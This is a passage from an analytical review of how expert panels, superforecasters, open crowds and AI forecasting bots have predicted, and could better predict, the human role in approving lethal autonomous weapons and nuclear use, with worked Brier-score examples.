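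The exact date is less clear. According to Altman, a Navy task force had begun fielding Corsairs in the region in late March. NDTV's *US Deploys Uncrewed Drone Boats In Conflict With Iran* described drone speedboats on patrol that could be used for surveillance or suicide attacks. If those boats carried explosives, the event may have happened some months before the strike. Barrett's (2026) *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* describes training that would not count, however many shells or explosives the Navy used, because it was an exercise.

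If July is taken as the date, the median forecast was ten months early, and the outcome fell well within the middle half of the panel's distribution. This is a respectable result for a forecast made almost four years earlier, but it is weak evidence of skill. The middle half of a well-calibrated panel's distribution should contain the outcome only half of the time, and one success doesn't show that a panel is calibrated.

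Metaculus does not appear to have published a resolution for either country. The median date for China has passed, but that alone doesn't count against the forecast, because the panel thought a later date was as likely as an earlier one. A Yes resolution would require credible public reports of an armed Chinese vessel on duty outside tests and exercises.

Even a perfect forecast on this question would reveal little about human roles, because remotely operated vessels count as well as autonomous ones. Central Command announced the strike without saying whether sailors steered the Corsairs into their targets or the boats navigated themselves. A follow-up question could be whether, by the end of 2030, the US Navy will publicly confirm that an uncrewed vessel has attacked, outside a test or exercise, a target that no person had selected. Secrecy would still affect the answer, but the question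 would at least concern a human decision.

### Nuclear catastrophe and AI harm

Two larger studies combine experts with "superforecasters", people who outperformed others in earlier forecasting tournaments. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent.

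The part of the study closest to human control concerns "failsafe reviews", in which every nuclear-armed state would look for ways that its weapons could be used by accident or inadvertently and plan how to reduce the danger. The median expert thought these reviews would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 per cent, from 5 per cent to 4 per cent. The median superforecaster expected a cut of 10 per cent, from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The experts gave the reviews a 15 per cent chance of happening, and the superforecasters gave them 7 per cent.

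A failsafe review could examine whether officers have enough time to question a computer's warning, but it could equally examine faulty wiring or a confused chain of command. The estimates therefore don't isolate the value of keeping a person in the loop. To measure that, organisers could describe a review that changes only the human role, for example by requiring two officers to check every warning against independent sensors.

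The study also shows that a panel can get much more effort from its members than an ordinary survey can. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. But neither this effort nor scoring the forecasts will quickly settle which group was right. If no catastrophe happens, the experts' forecast of 5 per cent scores 0.0025 and the superforecasters' 1 per cent scores 0.0001. The superforecasters' lower score would be better, but both groups thought that outcome very likely.

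The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public, has included questions on topics close to military autonomy. It devoted an earlier wave to security and geopolitics. In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives median estimates of 62 per cent for experts, 70 per cent for superforecasters and 35 per cent for the public.

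Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyber attacks, followed by "autonomous or AI-assisted military systems". That phrase covers both a drone that attacks by itself and an officer who approves a bad recommendation from software, so we can't tell which of them forecasters feared. None of the forecasts the institute highlights from this wave is about who must approve the use of force.

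The same wave shows how a strictly worded question can exclude relevant events. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the models were already public. Anyone using the forecast to judge whether governments will intervene in AI would therefore miss an intervention of the kind that interests them.

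### AI systems as forecasters

AI bots now compete with human forecasting panels. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. On a yes-or-no question, the gap between the teams' scores is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave the actual outcome. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the Pros led by an average of 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. On such questions, a 20-point lead means that the Pros gave the outcome about 22 per cent more probability than the bots did, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3 per cent more. The summer 2026 difference was well within what chance would produce.

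Four Pros still beat every individual bot, but Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

A second comparison, ForecastBench, gave a similar result. It scores AI systems against superforecasters on questions from forecasting platforms and questions that a program generates from data such as share prices and conflict records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, works rather like a small panel. It breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, gathers forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning to produce a final answer.

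The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and this estimate gets less reliable as time passes. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* added that many of the questions favour AI because they reward access to data, and that AI does worse on geopolitics, where data are sparse. It also cited a large superforecaster lead on questions from forecasting platforms, but Cassi's system had overtaken the superforecasters on those by July. In a later reply, *Not So Fast*, the company reported that AI had not equalled its superforecasters in client work, though it admitted the sample was small.

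Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a reason to be sceptical of AI forecasters. Robert de Neufville has the opposite interest because he works with a company that builds them, though in 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he considers them close. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament open to both people and machines.

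There is therefore good evidence that AI forecasts are as accurate as the Pros' on questions that resolve within a few months. It doesn't establish the same for questions such as whether an army will drop human approval of strikes in the 2030s. But the Pros' records also come mostly from short-term questions, so an organiser who rejects AI forecasts for lack of a long-term record should have similar doubts about the Pros.

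The main change for panels is that AI makes forecasts much easier to collect. Few experts will complete a nine-hour questionnaire and then answer it again with different wording. An AI system can answer hundreds of versions, so organisers could test how much a forecast changes when "remotely operated" becomes "autonomous", when the deadline moves from 2030 to 2040, or when they ask about adoption separately from disclosure. They could also repeat the questions every week to see which news changes the answers. Adding more bots doesn't automatically improve the forecasts, though. In the summer results that Wilson reports, a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12.08 points, far more than the team of the best ten did.

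People would then have more time to write the questions, a task neither comparison tests. Someone still has to decide that the questions should treat removing noise from a radio signal and choosing a target as separate events, and should distinguish a commander who approves a mission from one who approves each shot. Secrecy also limits both human forecasters and bots, however skilled they are. A bot that searches public reports has no more access than a Pro to the orders of a Chinese missile brigade, and if those orders stay secret, nobody will be able to score either forecaster's predictions about their contents.

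## Open crowds and online platforms

An open crowd admits anyone who signs up, including people with no forecasting record and no military experience. Organisers combine the answers and hope that the participants' mistakes will cancel out. Some organisers use crowds to collect ideas instead, and then variety matters more than accuracy. Both kinds of crowd have considered military autonomy, but seldom who will approve the use of force. The closest public question on this had attracted only 17 forecasters by October 2025.

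### Which errors cancel

The British scientist Francis Galton found that a crowd's combined guesses gave an accurate estimate of a cow's weight. In *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines*, Gurney, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) explain that this works because the guesses centre near the true weight. They warn that military crowds are often heavily biased. Operators in the field see things that headquarters staff can't, while the staff know classified details that they can't share with the operators. Most members of an open crowd have neither kind of knowledge and rely on the news.

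Suppose 100 people estimate what percentage of an army's drone strikes a person approved individually. Their estimates are typically wrong by 30 percentage points, in unrelated directions. Then they all read a news report whose figure is 20 points too high, and each person averages that figure with their own estimate.

| | Typical error of one person | Typical error of the crowd's average |
|---|---|---|
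| Own judgement only | 30 points | 30/√100 = 3 points |
| Half own judgement, half news report | √(15² + 10²) = 18 points | √(1.5² + 10²) = 10 points |

The report makes each person more accurate but the crowd less accurate. Everyone takes on half of the report's error, or 10 points, and that error would remain even if a million people took part. Gurney and colleagues cite a study of company earnings forecasts that found the same pattern. People with access to public information gave too little weight to what they knew privately, so their individual estimates improved while the crowd's got worse.

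The example favors the crowd because it assumes that each of the 100 people has independent information. On a question about strike approvals, most of them would have only the news report, so their average would mostly reflect it. Participants who consult the same AI model would also share its errors.

Gurney and colleagues propose using machine-learning models to give more weight to well-informed people and correct for known biases. Their paper is preliminary, and they have not yet shown that the approach works in military operations. It also wouldn't help if nobody in the crowd was well informed, which is likely when the relevant orders are secret.

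### What Metaculus has asked

Metaculus opened the question closest to the subject on 19 May 2025. Forecasters on it predict when a G-20 country will field lethal AI weapons that are "fully-autonomous", with "no human-in-the-loop". In one 2025 reading, the median date was May 2031. The crowd gave a 25 per cent chance of a date before late April 2029, a 25 per cent chance of one after July 2037, and a 7.4 per cent chance that it would not happen before January 2050. An October 2025 listing on Metaculus showed a median of April 2031 and an upper quartile of June 2036. Both readings came from 17 forecasters and predate the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the order to update Directive 3000.09, so the crowd's view may have changed since.

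The wording may explain some of the spread. Someone who took "no human-in-the-loop" literally could answer that the Phalanx already qualifies in its automatic mode. Someone who focused on "fully-autonomous" might require a weapon that nobody can stop, and give a date in the 2040s. The organisers could test this by describing three specific weapons and asking for a date for each.

Metaculus has also asked about policies, pledges and treaties:

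| Question (shortened) | Forecasters | Crowd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the next US Nuclear Posture Review say that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons? | 41 | 78% | Yes |
| How many of the top ten AI companies will pledge not to develop lethal autonomous weapons? | 96 | 6.23 | 2 |
| Will AI's major professional society take a position on "killer robots"? | 15 | 17% | No |
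| Will the United States sign a treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons before 2031? | 48 | 5% | Still open in October 2025 |

Metaculus asked whether the Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which an American administration sets out its nuclear policy, would "explicitly affirm" that humans must make decisions about nuclear weapons. The question opened in November 2021 and resolved on 27 October 2022. The review did affirm this, and the crowd's forecast of 78 per cent had a good Brier score of 0.22², or about 0.05. The crowd correctly predicted a declaration, but its score doesn't show whether it could predict how officers will treat a computer's warning, or how much of the President's information will come from software.

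On a related Metaculus question, a crowd of 101 forecasters gave a 95 per cent chance that the President would still have unrestricted authority to use nuclear weapons by 2030. If that is right, the formal decision will stay with one person, who may have only minutes to make it and little chance to check the advice.

The largest crowd in the table made the worst forecast. When Anthony, a Metaculus user, asked about the AI companies' pledges in July 2018, the crowd expected about six of the ten to make one within months, but only two did. The forecasters may all have overestimated how much the companies cared about the issue, and averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. The forecast for Metaculus' *Will the AI's major professional society take a position on "killer robots"?* was better (Brier score about 0.03), but "no" is usually a safe answer when a question asks whether an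 organisation will do something new.

In December 2024, 46 forecasters gave the treaty a median probability of 11 per cent and a mean of 15.7 per cent, according to a reading of the question that lists crule, another Metaculus user, as its author. The mean was higher because some people gave much higher probabilities than the rest. By October 2025 the crowd's forecast had fallen to 5 per cent. Only two more people had joined, so most of the fall presumably came from forecasters who revised their answers. Even a correct forecast would be weak evidence about human roles, because a country can refuse to sign a ban and still require an officer to approve every strike.

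All four questions in the table are about what organisations will say or sign. Such events are easy to verify and well covered in the news, so an open crowd has a fair chance of predicting them. The G-20 question is about what armed forces will do. It is the most relevant of the five, but it has one of the smallest crowds and its meaning is the least certain.

### Splitting up a large question

"Will people still control the use of force in 2040?" is too vague for a crowd to forecast. *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, tests a way to break up such broad questions. Its test question was how the relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley would develop.

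Page began by interviewing 17 stakeholders from the Pentagon, industry and academia. They described what a better or worse relationship would look like and what might make it better or worse. Page used the interviews to derive two measures of the relationship (contracts, and the Pentagon's access to technical talent) and six factors that could affect it, such as Chinese military aggression and protests by technology workers. Page then chose 19 specific events or trends that partly captured these measures and factors.

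The stakeholders then completed a survey in which they forecast each of the 19 items, judged how each factor would affect the relationship, and said how they expected the relationship to change over five years. Ten expected it to improve, and seven expected it to stay the same or get worse. Meanwhile, CSET put the 19 items to the open crowd on its platform, Foretell, which has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative. By 4 November 2021, 382 people had made more than 2,700 forecasts. Many of the platform's members were graduate students or professionals interested in technology and security.

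Page could then look for the source of the stakeholders' disagreement. People may disagree about a large question because they expect different events, or because they expect the same event to have different effects. A crowd's forecast can help only in the first case. For example, two officers may disagree about whether their army will let drones attack without approval. If only one of them expects the enemy to jam radio links, a crowd could forecast the jamming. If both expect jamming, but one thinks the army will respond by allowing such attacks and the other thinks it will ground the drones, a forecast of jamming won't reduce their disagreement.

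One of the 19 items was whether the US military would acknowledge, within a year, using an autonomously operated drone to identify a human target and deploy lethal force against it. Page included it as a sign of public distrust, because stakeholders often said in interviews that American use of such a weapon could make people trust the military less.

| Who forecast | Probability of an acknowledged strike |
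|---|---|
| Stakeholders who expected a better relationship | 7% |
| Stakeholders who expected the same or a worse relationship | 16% |
| All stakeholders | 10% |
| Crowd (184 forecasts, by 4 November 2021) | 17% |

The crowd agreed more with the stakeholders who were more pessimistic about the relationship. Several members of the crowd thought Russia or China might use such a drone first and the United States might respond in kind. This reasoning is useful to a policymaker because it identifies a development to watch for. The figures are weaker evidence, because the gap between the two groups of stakeholders was not one of the three differences that Page found statistically significant, and with only 17 people it could easily be due to chance.

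Page describes the crowd as a reliable third party that can arbitrate between stakeholders. That description suits an item such as technology companies' revenue, where everyone has the same published data. It is harder to accept for autonomous strikes, because some stakeholders had worked with the Pentagon and may have known things the crowd didn't, in which case the crowd could simply be wrong where it disagreed with them.

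The resolution criteria were better than those of many questions on the subject. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, someone with the authority to speak on the matter had to make the statement. The drone had to meet the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon and to have operated autonomously during the attack, so an officer's remark that a drone "uses AI" would not have counted.

The one-year period moved forward every quarter. A forecast made in November 2021 covered January to December 2022, while one made the following January covered April 2022 to March 2023. This kept the question current but made it harder to compare answers from different dates. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *U.S. distrust of military/government* gives an undated crowd forecast of 24 per cent, with the stakeholders still at 10 per cent because they had answered only once. The crowd may have become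 more or less worried since November, or it may have been forecasting a different year.

Nobody scored either forecast, because the question closed in January 2022 and an administrator voided it. A single result would not have shown which group had judged better anyway. If the true probability was 17 per cent, the crowd's expected Brier score would be better than the stakeholders' by 0.07², or about 0.005. Chance would typically move the difference on one question by about 0.05. The crowd's expected lead would reach twice the typical effect of chance on the average difference only after about 460 similar, unrelated questions.

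Researchers could still apply the method to human control. They might ask drone operators, lawyers and procurement officials what would make their army stop requiring human approval of each strike. If the answers included jamming, staff shortages and an enemy that had already dropped the requirement, they could write a question about each, and the crowd could forecast the events that leave public evidence. The interviews would be at least as valuable as the forecasts because they would show which events the people involved think matter.

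### Crowds run by defence institutes

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) ran a much larger test of open forecasting from 2017 to 2020. Beadle (2018) explains in *FFIs prediksjonsturnering* that nobody had ever measured how accurately Norway's defence community predicted events, although its plans depended on such predictions. In Beadle's view, defence planners' predictions can be inexact as long as the errors are small enough for the armed forces to adapt.

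Anyone in Norway could enter FFI's forecasting tournament, and more than 800 people had entered by January 2018. Each month they received five questions by email and gave a probability for every possible answer. FFI sent them their scores and rankings as the questions resolved. It used a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for all the answers and runs from 0 to 2, so the Metaculus crowd's score of 0.05 on the Nuclear Posture Review would be about 0.10 on FFI's scale.

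The tournament eventually covered 240 questions (FFI, 2021) and collected half a million predictions (FFI's profile *Alexander W. Beadle*). Officers, researchers and interested amateurs all answered the same questions, so FFI could compare their accuracy. This is a big advantage over the surveys of military experts, which included no amateurs for comparison.

The planned topics included technology and future warfare, but the example questions in FFI (2022) are about Russian aircraft in Norwegian airspace, Russian live-fire exercises and Norway's defence spending. None concerns autonomy or human approval. A good score on such questions might show that someone understands Russia and the Norwegian budget, which is only part of what they would need to forecast the human role in targeting.

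FFI also compared participants with simple forecasting rules, including one that always predicts no change. This would be a demanding test for forecasts of human roles, because armies rarely change their rules on approval. If an army changed them once in ten years, always predicting no change would give an average Brier score of 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale. Predicting a 10 per cent chance of change every year would give 0.09, which is barely better. To do clearly better, a crowd would have to predict the year of the change.

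Researchers in Sweden have worked on judgements that are harder to score. *Crowd Assessment of the Military Utility of Future Technologies* (2025) presents a web application, built by Dansarie, Andersson and Silfverskiöld, for an existing method of assessing how useful a future technology would be to armed forces. Participants contribute anonymously and at different times, so a captain and an engineer in different cities can assess the same technology without meeting.

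Dansarie and colleagues showed that people could complete assessments this way and stay anonymous, though the application needed to be easier to use. They thought the changes would probably make the method more valid, but they did not test this with a large crowd. They recommend real assessments with large, varied groups of experts and students. One such test could have two separate groups assess the same technology. If one group found an autonomous drone very useful because it needs no operator and the other found it useless for the same reason, the result would depend too much on who took part. Agreement between the groups would be encouraging but would not prove them right, since both might have read the same optimistic description of the drone.

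Another Swedish project shows how to compare crowds. In February 2025, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Glimt* (2025) introduced an open forecasting platform to help Ukraine and invited "understimulated seniors, procrastinating students and night-feeding mothers" to take part. Glimt, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative later asked their crowds the same two questions, on the timing and durability of a possible ceasefire. Asking all three crowds the G-20 question would show whether the 2031 median depends on the habits of 17 Metaculus users. The crowds could still all make the same mistake if they read the same reports about Russian drones.

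### The Navy's online game

The US Navy used a game open to the public to collect ideas about the place of people alongside very capable machines. The game opened on 27 March 2017 and was due to last a week. Its subject was the "singularity", which the Office of Naval Research's *Crowdsourced Collaboration* (2017) described as the possible emergence of greater-than-human intelligence from increasingly powerful technology. The Navy hoped for more than 1,000 players and welcomed people with no naval or technical background. Garth Jensen, who led the project, said in Science Update's *Crowdsourcing Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that the Navy was asking people to help think through "what is the place of humans" after the singularity.

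The players were asked what concepts for "human machine teaming" they might develop as the singularity approached, and how the Navy should organise itself as the world grew more complex. They posted ideas on short cards, and other players could expand, counter, explore or adapt each idea. Players posted about 8,000 cards, according to *One in a Million*, Bellonio's (2018) master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. The organisers chose 42 ideas to be developed into action plans, which set out who would do what, and how.

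The lesson of the game's introductory video was that people and machines do better together, and that the Navy must learn to team with its machines. The video used the example of a chess tournament in which two amateurs with three modest computers beat grandmasters who had advanced machines. Players who thought that some decisions should involve no machines, or that people would soon add nothing to the team, had to argue against the game's premise. Support for teaming in the players' cards is therefore weak evidence that the public independently expected or wanted it.

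The players also influenced one another, as the organisers intended. This influence helps people improve an idea but makes popularity a poor measure of independent support. Bellonio found that the cards chosen for action plans had attracted significantly more follow-up ideas than the others, while their authors had not posted significantly more cards. Replies may have gone to the best ideas, or to ideas that appeared early or that the organisers had highlighted. The best idea may even have been on a card that nobody noticed.

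Bellonio used software to group words that often occurred together. Several groups concerned ethics and law, and the action plans included proposals for ethical AI and for training people and machines to understand each other's thinking. Another group linked "weapons", "authority" and "command" with "kill switches", which Bellonio interpreted as a way to stop machines if the singularity went too far. A researcher would have to read the cards to find out what the players meant, because word groups can't show who they thought should hold the switch. An officer watching a single drone might be able to use one in time, whereas someone supervising hundreds might not know which drone to stop.

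One action plan covered decentralised control and drone swarms, which could be a good starting point for forecasting. The Navy could ask an open crowd to forecast whether, by the end of 2030, it will publish a requirement that a single operator be able to halt an entire swarm during an attack. The question would again be about declared policy, but the policy would at least specify something a person must be able to do.

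## How accurate such judgements are over decades

No published study seems to have scored forecasts of human roles in war against what happened ten to thirty years later. The Air Force Delphi's forecasts run to 2039 and the Hamburg survey's to 2040, so it is too early to score either. Researchers have scored long-range forecasts of nuclear proliferation, national borders and military technology, and the results are better than a sceptic might expect. They are weakest for borders, which, like human roles, depend on war and politics.

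### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The best evidence comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues' *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. Fifteen of the 47 forecasters counted as experts on proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group as experts on borders.

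Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other assigns every case a probability of change equal to how often change actually occurred. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so the second rule is hard to beat. The table shows average Brier scores (lower is better).

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
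| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons: no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts did much better than both rules over 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9 per cent to the rest, while the other forecasters gave 52 and 13 per cent. When the experts put the probability above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others.

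Expertise made no difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders. Both groups still beat the simple rules, but over 25 years they only narrowly beat the rule that used the actual frequency. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political science has no equally firm principles for predicting when borders move.

An army can't hand targeting to software it doesn't have, so specialists may be able to rule out many armies doing so in the next ten years, much as the proliferation experts ruled out most countries. Whether an army that has the software stops requiring human approval will depend on its wars, leaders and enemies, and the border results are probably the better guide to that question.

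The proliferation result also rests on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The main significance test compares 126 pairs of scores, but these come from 42 questions at three horizons, and Pakistan and North Korea appear in both years' questions. The experts may have had real insight into South Asia and North Korea, but three countries are too few to show how they would do elsewhere. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose variables that change slowly, to give forecasters a realistic chance of success, and they describe the period as placid.

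Tetlock and colleagues also tested whether people give consistent probabilities over different time horizons. If a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance that an army will drop human approval within five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, the chance over 25 years should be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Forecasters in the study tended to raise their estimates for longer horizons by less than this formula implies. That could be reasonable if they expected the risk to fall, but the researchers suspect that people stay too close to their first number. Organisers who ask for only one date or one horizon cannot detect this problem.

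### Military technology forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported an average accuracy of 76 per cent for 81 forecasts for about 2020. The forecasts came from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology had arrived, with between four and ten of them assessing each forecast.

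Assessors scored each forecast from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true") and could give partial credit. A forecast was entirely true if, somewhere in the world, the system it described had passed its tests as a complete product, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. When assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing assessment and gave special consideration to the assessors who knew the field best.

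The forecasts did best on sensing (0.95) and on cyber and electronic warfare (0.94), followed by command and control (0.81). They did worst on weapons that fire at visible targets (0.50). The average score was 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of military AI, which is mostly an information technology.

The 76 per cent is hard to interpret, though, because Kott and Perconti had no baseline. One forecast was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield, which took little foresight in the 1990s. Two others contradicted each other. One was that laser weapons would not be available on aircraft, and the other was that an aircraft's laser would be able to destroy another aircraft, so we can learn little from them about whether forecasters in general understood lasers. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats,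 left out vague statements, and excluded technologies too sensitive to assess from public sources.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on the grading rule. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study of technology forecasts in which only 14 per cent of those looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. To count as a success, the event had to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1996 about 2020, this means between about 2013 and 2027. A forecast of a weapon that arrived in 2005 would fail that test but pass Kott and Perconti's, which only required the weapon to exist by 2020. Their 76 per cent therefore offers some reassurance to a planner who wants to know whether something will eventually be possible, but the 14 per cent is more relevant to one who needs to know when.

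In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) put the accuracy of such forecasts at "76% or better", depending on how accuracy is defined. The highest figure in their original study was 89%, which included forecasts that pointed to a promising line of research even if nobody had built the system. By that standard, a forecast of fully autonomous infantry could count as accurate long before any army had them.

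Kott and Perconti say that the most serious omission from their study is the technologies that forecasters failed to predict. Under their method, a forecaster who made ten correct predictions but missed the most important invention of the period would still get a perfect score. None of the 81 statements mentions machine learning, although some describe things it now does, such as recognising targets automatically. Kott argues in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (2019) that disciplined forecasting could have warned the US Army in the 1990s that its Future Combat System was decades too early. That is plausible, but avoiding a premature programme is easier than anticipating an unexpected technology.

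Several of the forecasts are about what autonomous machines would be able to do. One was that a gun would find a target and fire automatically, and another was that loitering munitions would home in on tanks by themselves. None of the 81 forecasts covers what armies would allow such machines to do, because Kott and Perconti deliberately left out politics. They thought that technology and political-military developments "deserve to be forecasted separately". That is a sensible way to study technology, but it excludes the decisions that determine the human role.

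### Three years of the existential risk tournament

The evidence on AI covers a much shorter period. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

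Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
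| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four surprises all came from the rapid improvement of language models, so they are not independent. Forecasters underestimated that improvement but overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it actually cost $7.50.

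Earlier forecasters underestimated AI, which suggests they may have expected people to stay in the loop because machines could not yet do the job. That reason is disappearing, but armies will not necessarily remove people. Forecasters who underestimated the software could still be right about human approval if governments insist on it.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The group's median was much more accurate than the typical individual, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. This is a good reason to start any forecast of human roles from the trend. That requires a record of, say, the share of strikes that people approved individually each year, and secrecy makes such a record hard to build.

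### Permission, publicity and changing words

Human roles are harder to forecast than technology partly because armies can reverse their decisions. A weapon that passed its tests in 2018 still existed, or at least could be rebuilt, in 2020. An army that stops requiring human approval during a war in 2038 might restore the requirement in 2041, after its drones kill a column of refugees. A forecaster asked whether the army will drop the requirement by 2045 needs to know whether the question concerns the rules in force in 2045 or any change before then, because in this example the two versions have opposite answers.

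A single war could change the rules on human control of weapons in many armies at once. Jamming that cuts drones off from their operators gives every army involved the same reason to let the drones attack on their own. Forecasters who fail to predict the war would therefore be wrong about all of those armies.

Forecasts can also influence the decisions they describe, as Gordon and Helmer recognised in 1964. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) gives an example. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence judged in autumn 2022 that there was a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled its troops in Kherson. This fear apparently led Washington to warn Moscow of the consequences. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, but this doesn't show that the estimate was too high, since it applied only to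 an encirclement and the warnings may have worked.

A forecast that China will stop requiring human approval for autonomous weapons could lead the Pentagon to stop requiring it first or to propose a treaty. A Brier score would not distinguish the forecast's influence on events from the forecaster's skill.

The meanings of words can also change between a forecast and its scoring. By 2045, people may use "in the loop" for an officer who approves a list of 300 targets at once, or for an engineer who sets a swarm's limits before a war. Suppose someone gives a 30 per cent chance that humans will be in the loop in 2045. If the judge applies today's meaning and the answer is no, the forecast gets a good Brier score of 0.09. If the judge applies the later meaning and the answer is yes, the same forecast about the same army gets a poor score of 0.49.

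Tetlock and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem because India had detonated a nuclear device in 1974 without declaring itself a nuclear power. They found that counting India as a declared power in the five years after 1988 made almost no difference to the five-year scores. But India was one country among many, whereas a change in the meaning of "in the loop" would apply to every army in the study and could change all the answers together.

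To reduce the risk, a question could ask whether the weapon can fire only after a person who can see current sensor data on that target has ordered each strike. It should also name who will judge the answer and tell them to apply the definition as written. If software summarises the sensor data for that person in 2045, the judge will still have to decide whether the person "sees" it.

### Lessons from forecasts of nuclear escalation

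Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, tested how well people can forecast whether crises will escalate, an even more difficult subject. In 2024 they held three workshops with a total of 36 specialists and skilled forecasters. In each workshop, participants considered four imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. They estimated the chance that a crisis would escalate through a series of steps, from 25 deaths up to nuclear strikes on an American state.

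Their answers differed enormously. In one of the China scenarios, the highest and lowest estimates of the probability of such strikes were twenty orders of magnitude apart. If the crisis happened once a second, one participant's estimate implied a wait of about 11 seconds for an all-out nuclear war, while another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Kwong and colleagues found no relationship between participants' expertise and their estimates.

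Part of the explanation is that differences at each step multiply. For an outcome that requires five steps, giving each a 10 per cent chance yields 1 in 100,000, while giving each a 1 per cent chance yields 1 in 10 billion. Forecasts of human roles can also involve several steps, but the steps are usually less unlikely. Suppose an army will stop requiring human approval only if the software works, the government permits it, commanders trust it and a war creates the need. A forecaster who gives each step 80 per cent arrives at 41 per cent overall, while one who gives each 50 per cent arrives at 6 per cent. These forecasters still disagree seriously, but their estimates differ by a factor of about seven, far less than in the first example.

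Forecasters have more past cases to draw on for military autonomy than for nuclear weapons, which countries have used in only one war. Armies have often introduced weapons that need less supervision, and navies have let guns such as the Phalanx fire automatically for decades. Forecasters could count such changes to estimate base rates, though they would disagree about which ones resemble an army no longer requiring human approval for strikes on people.

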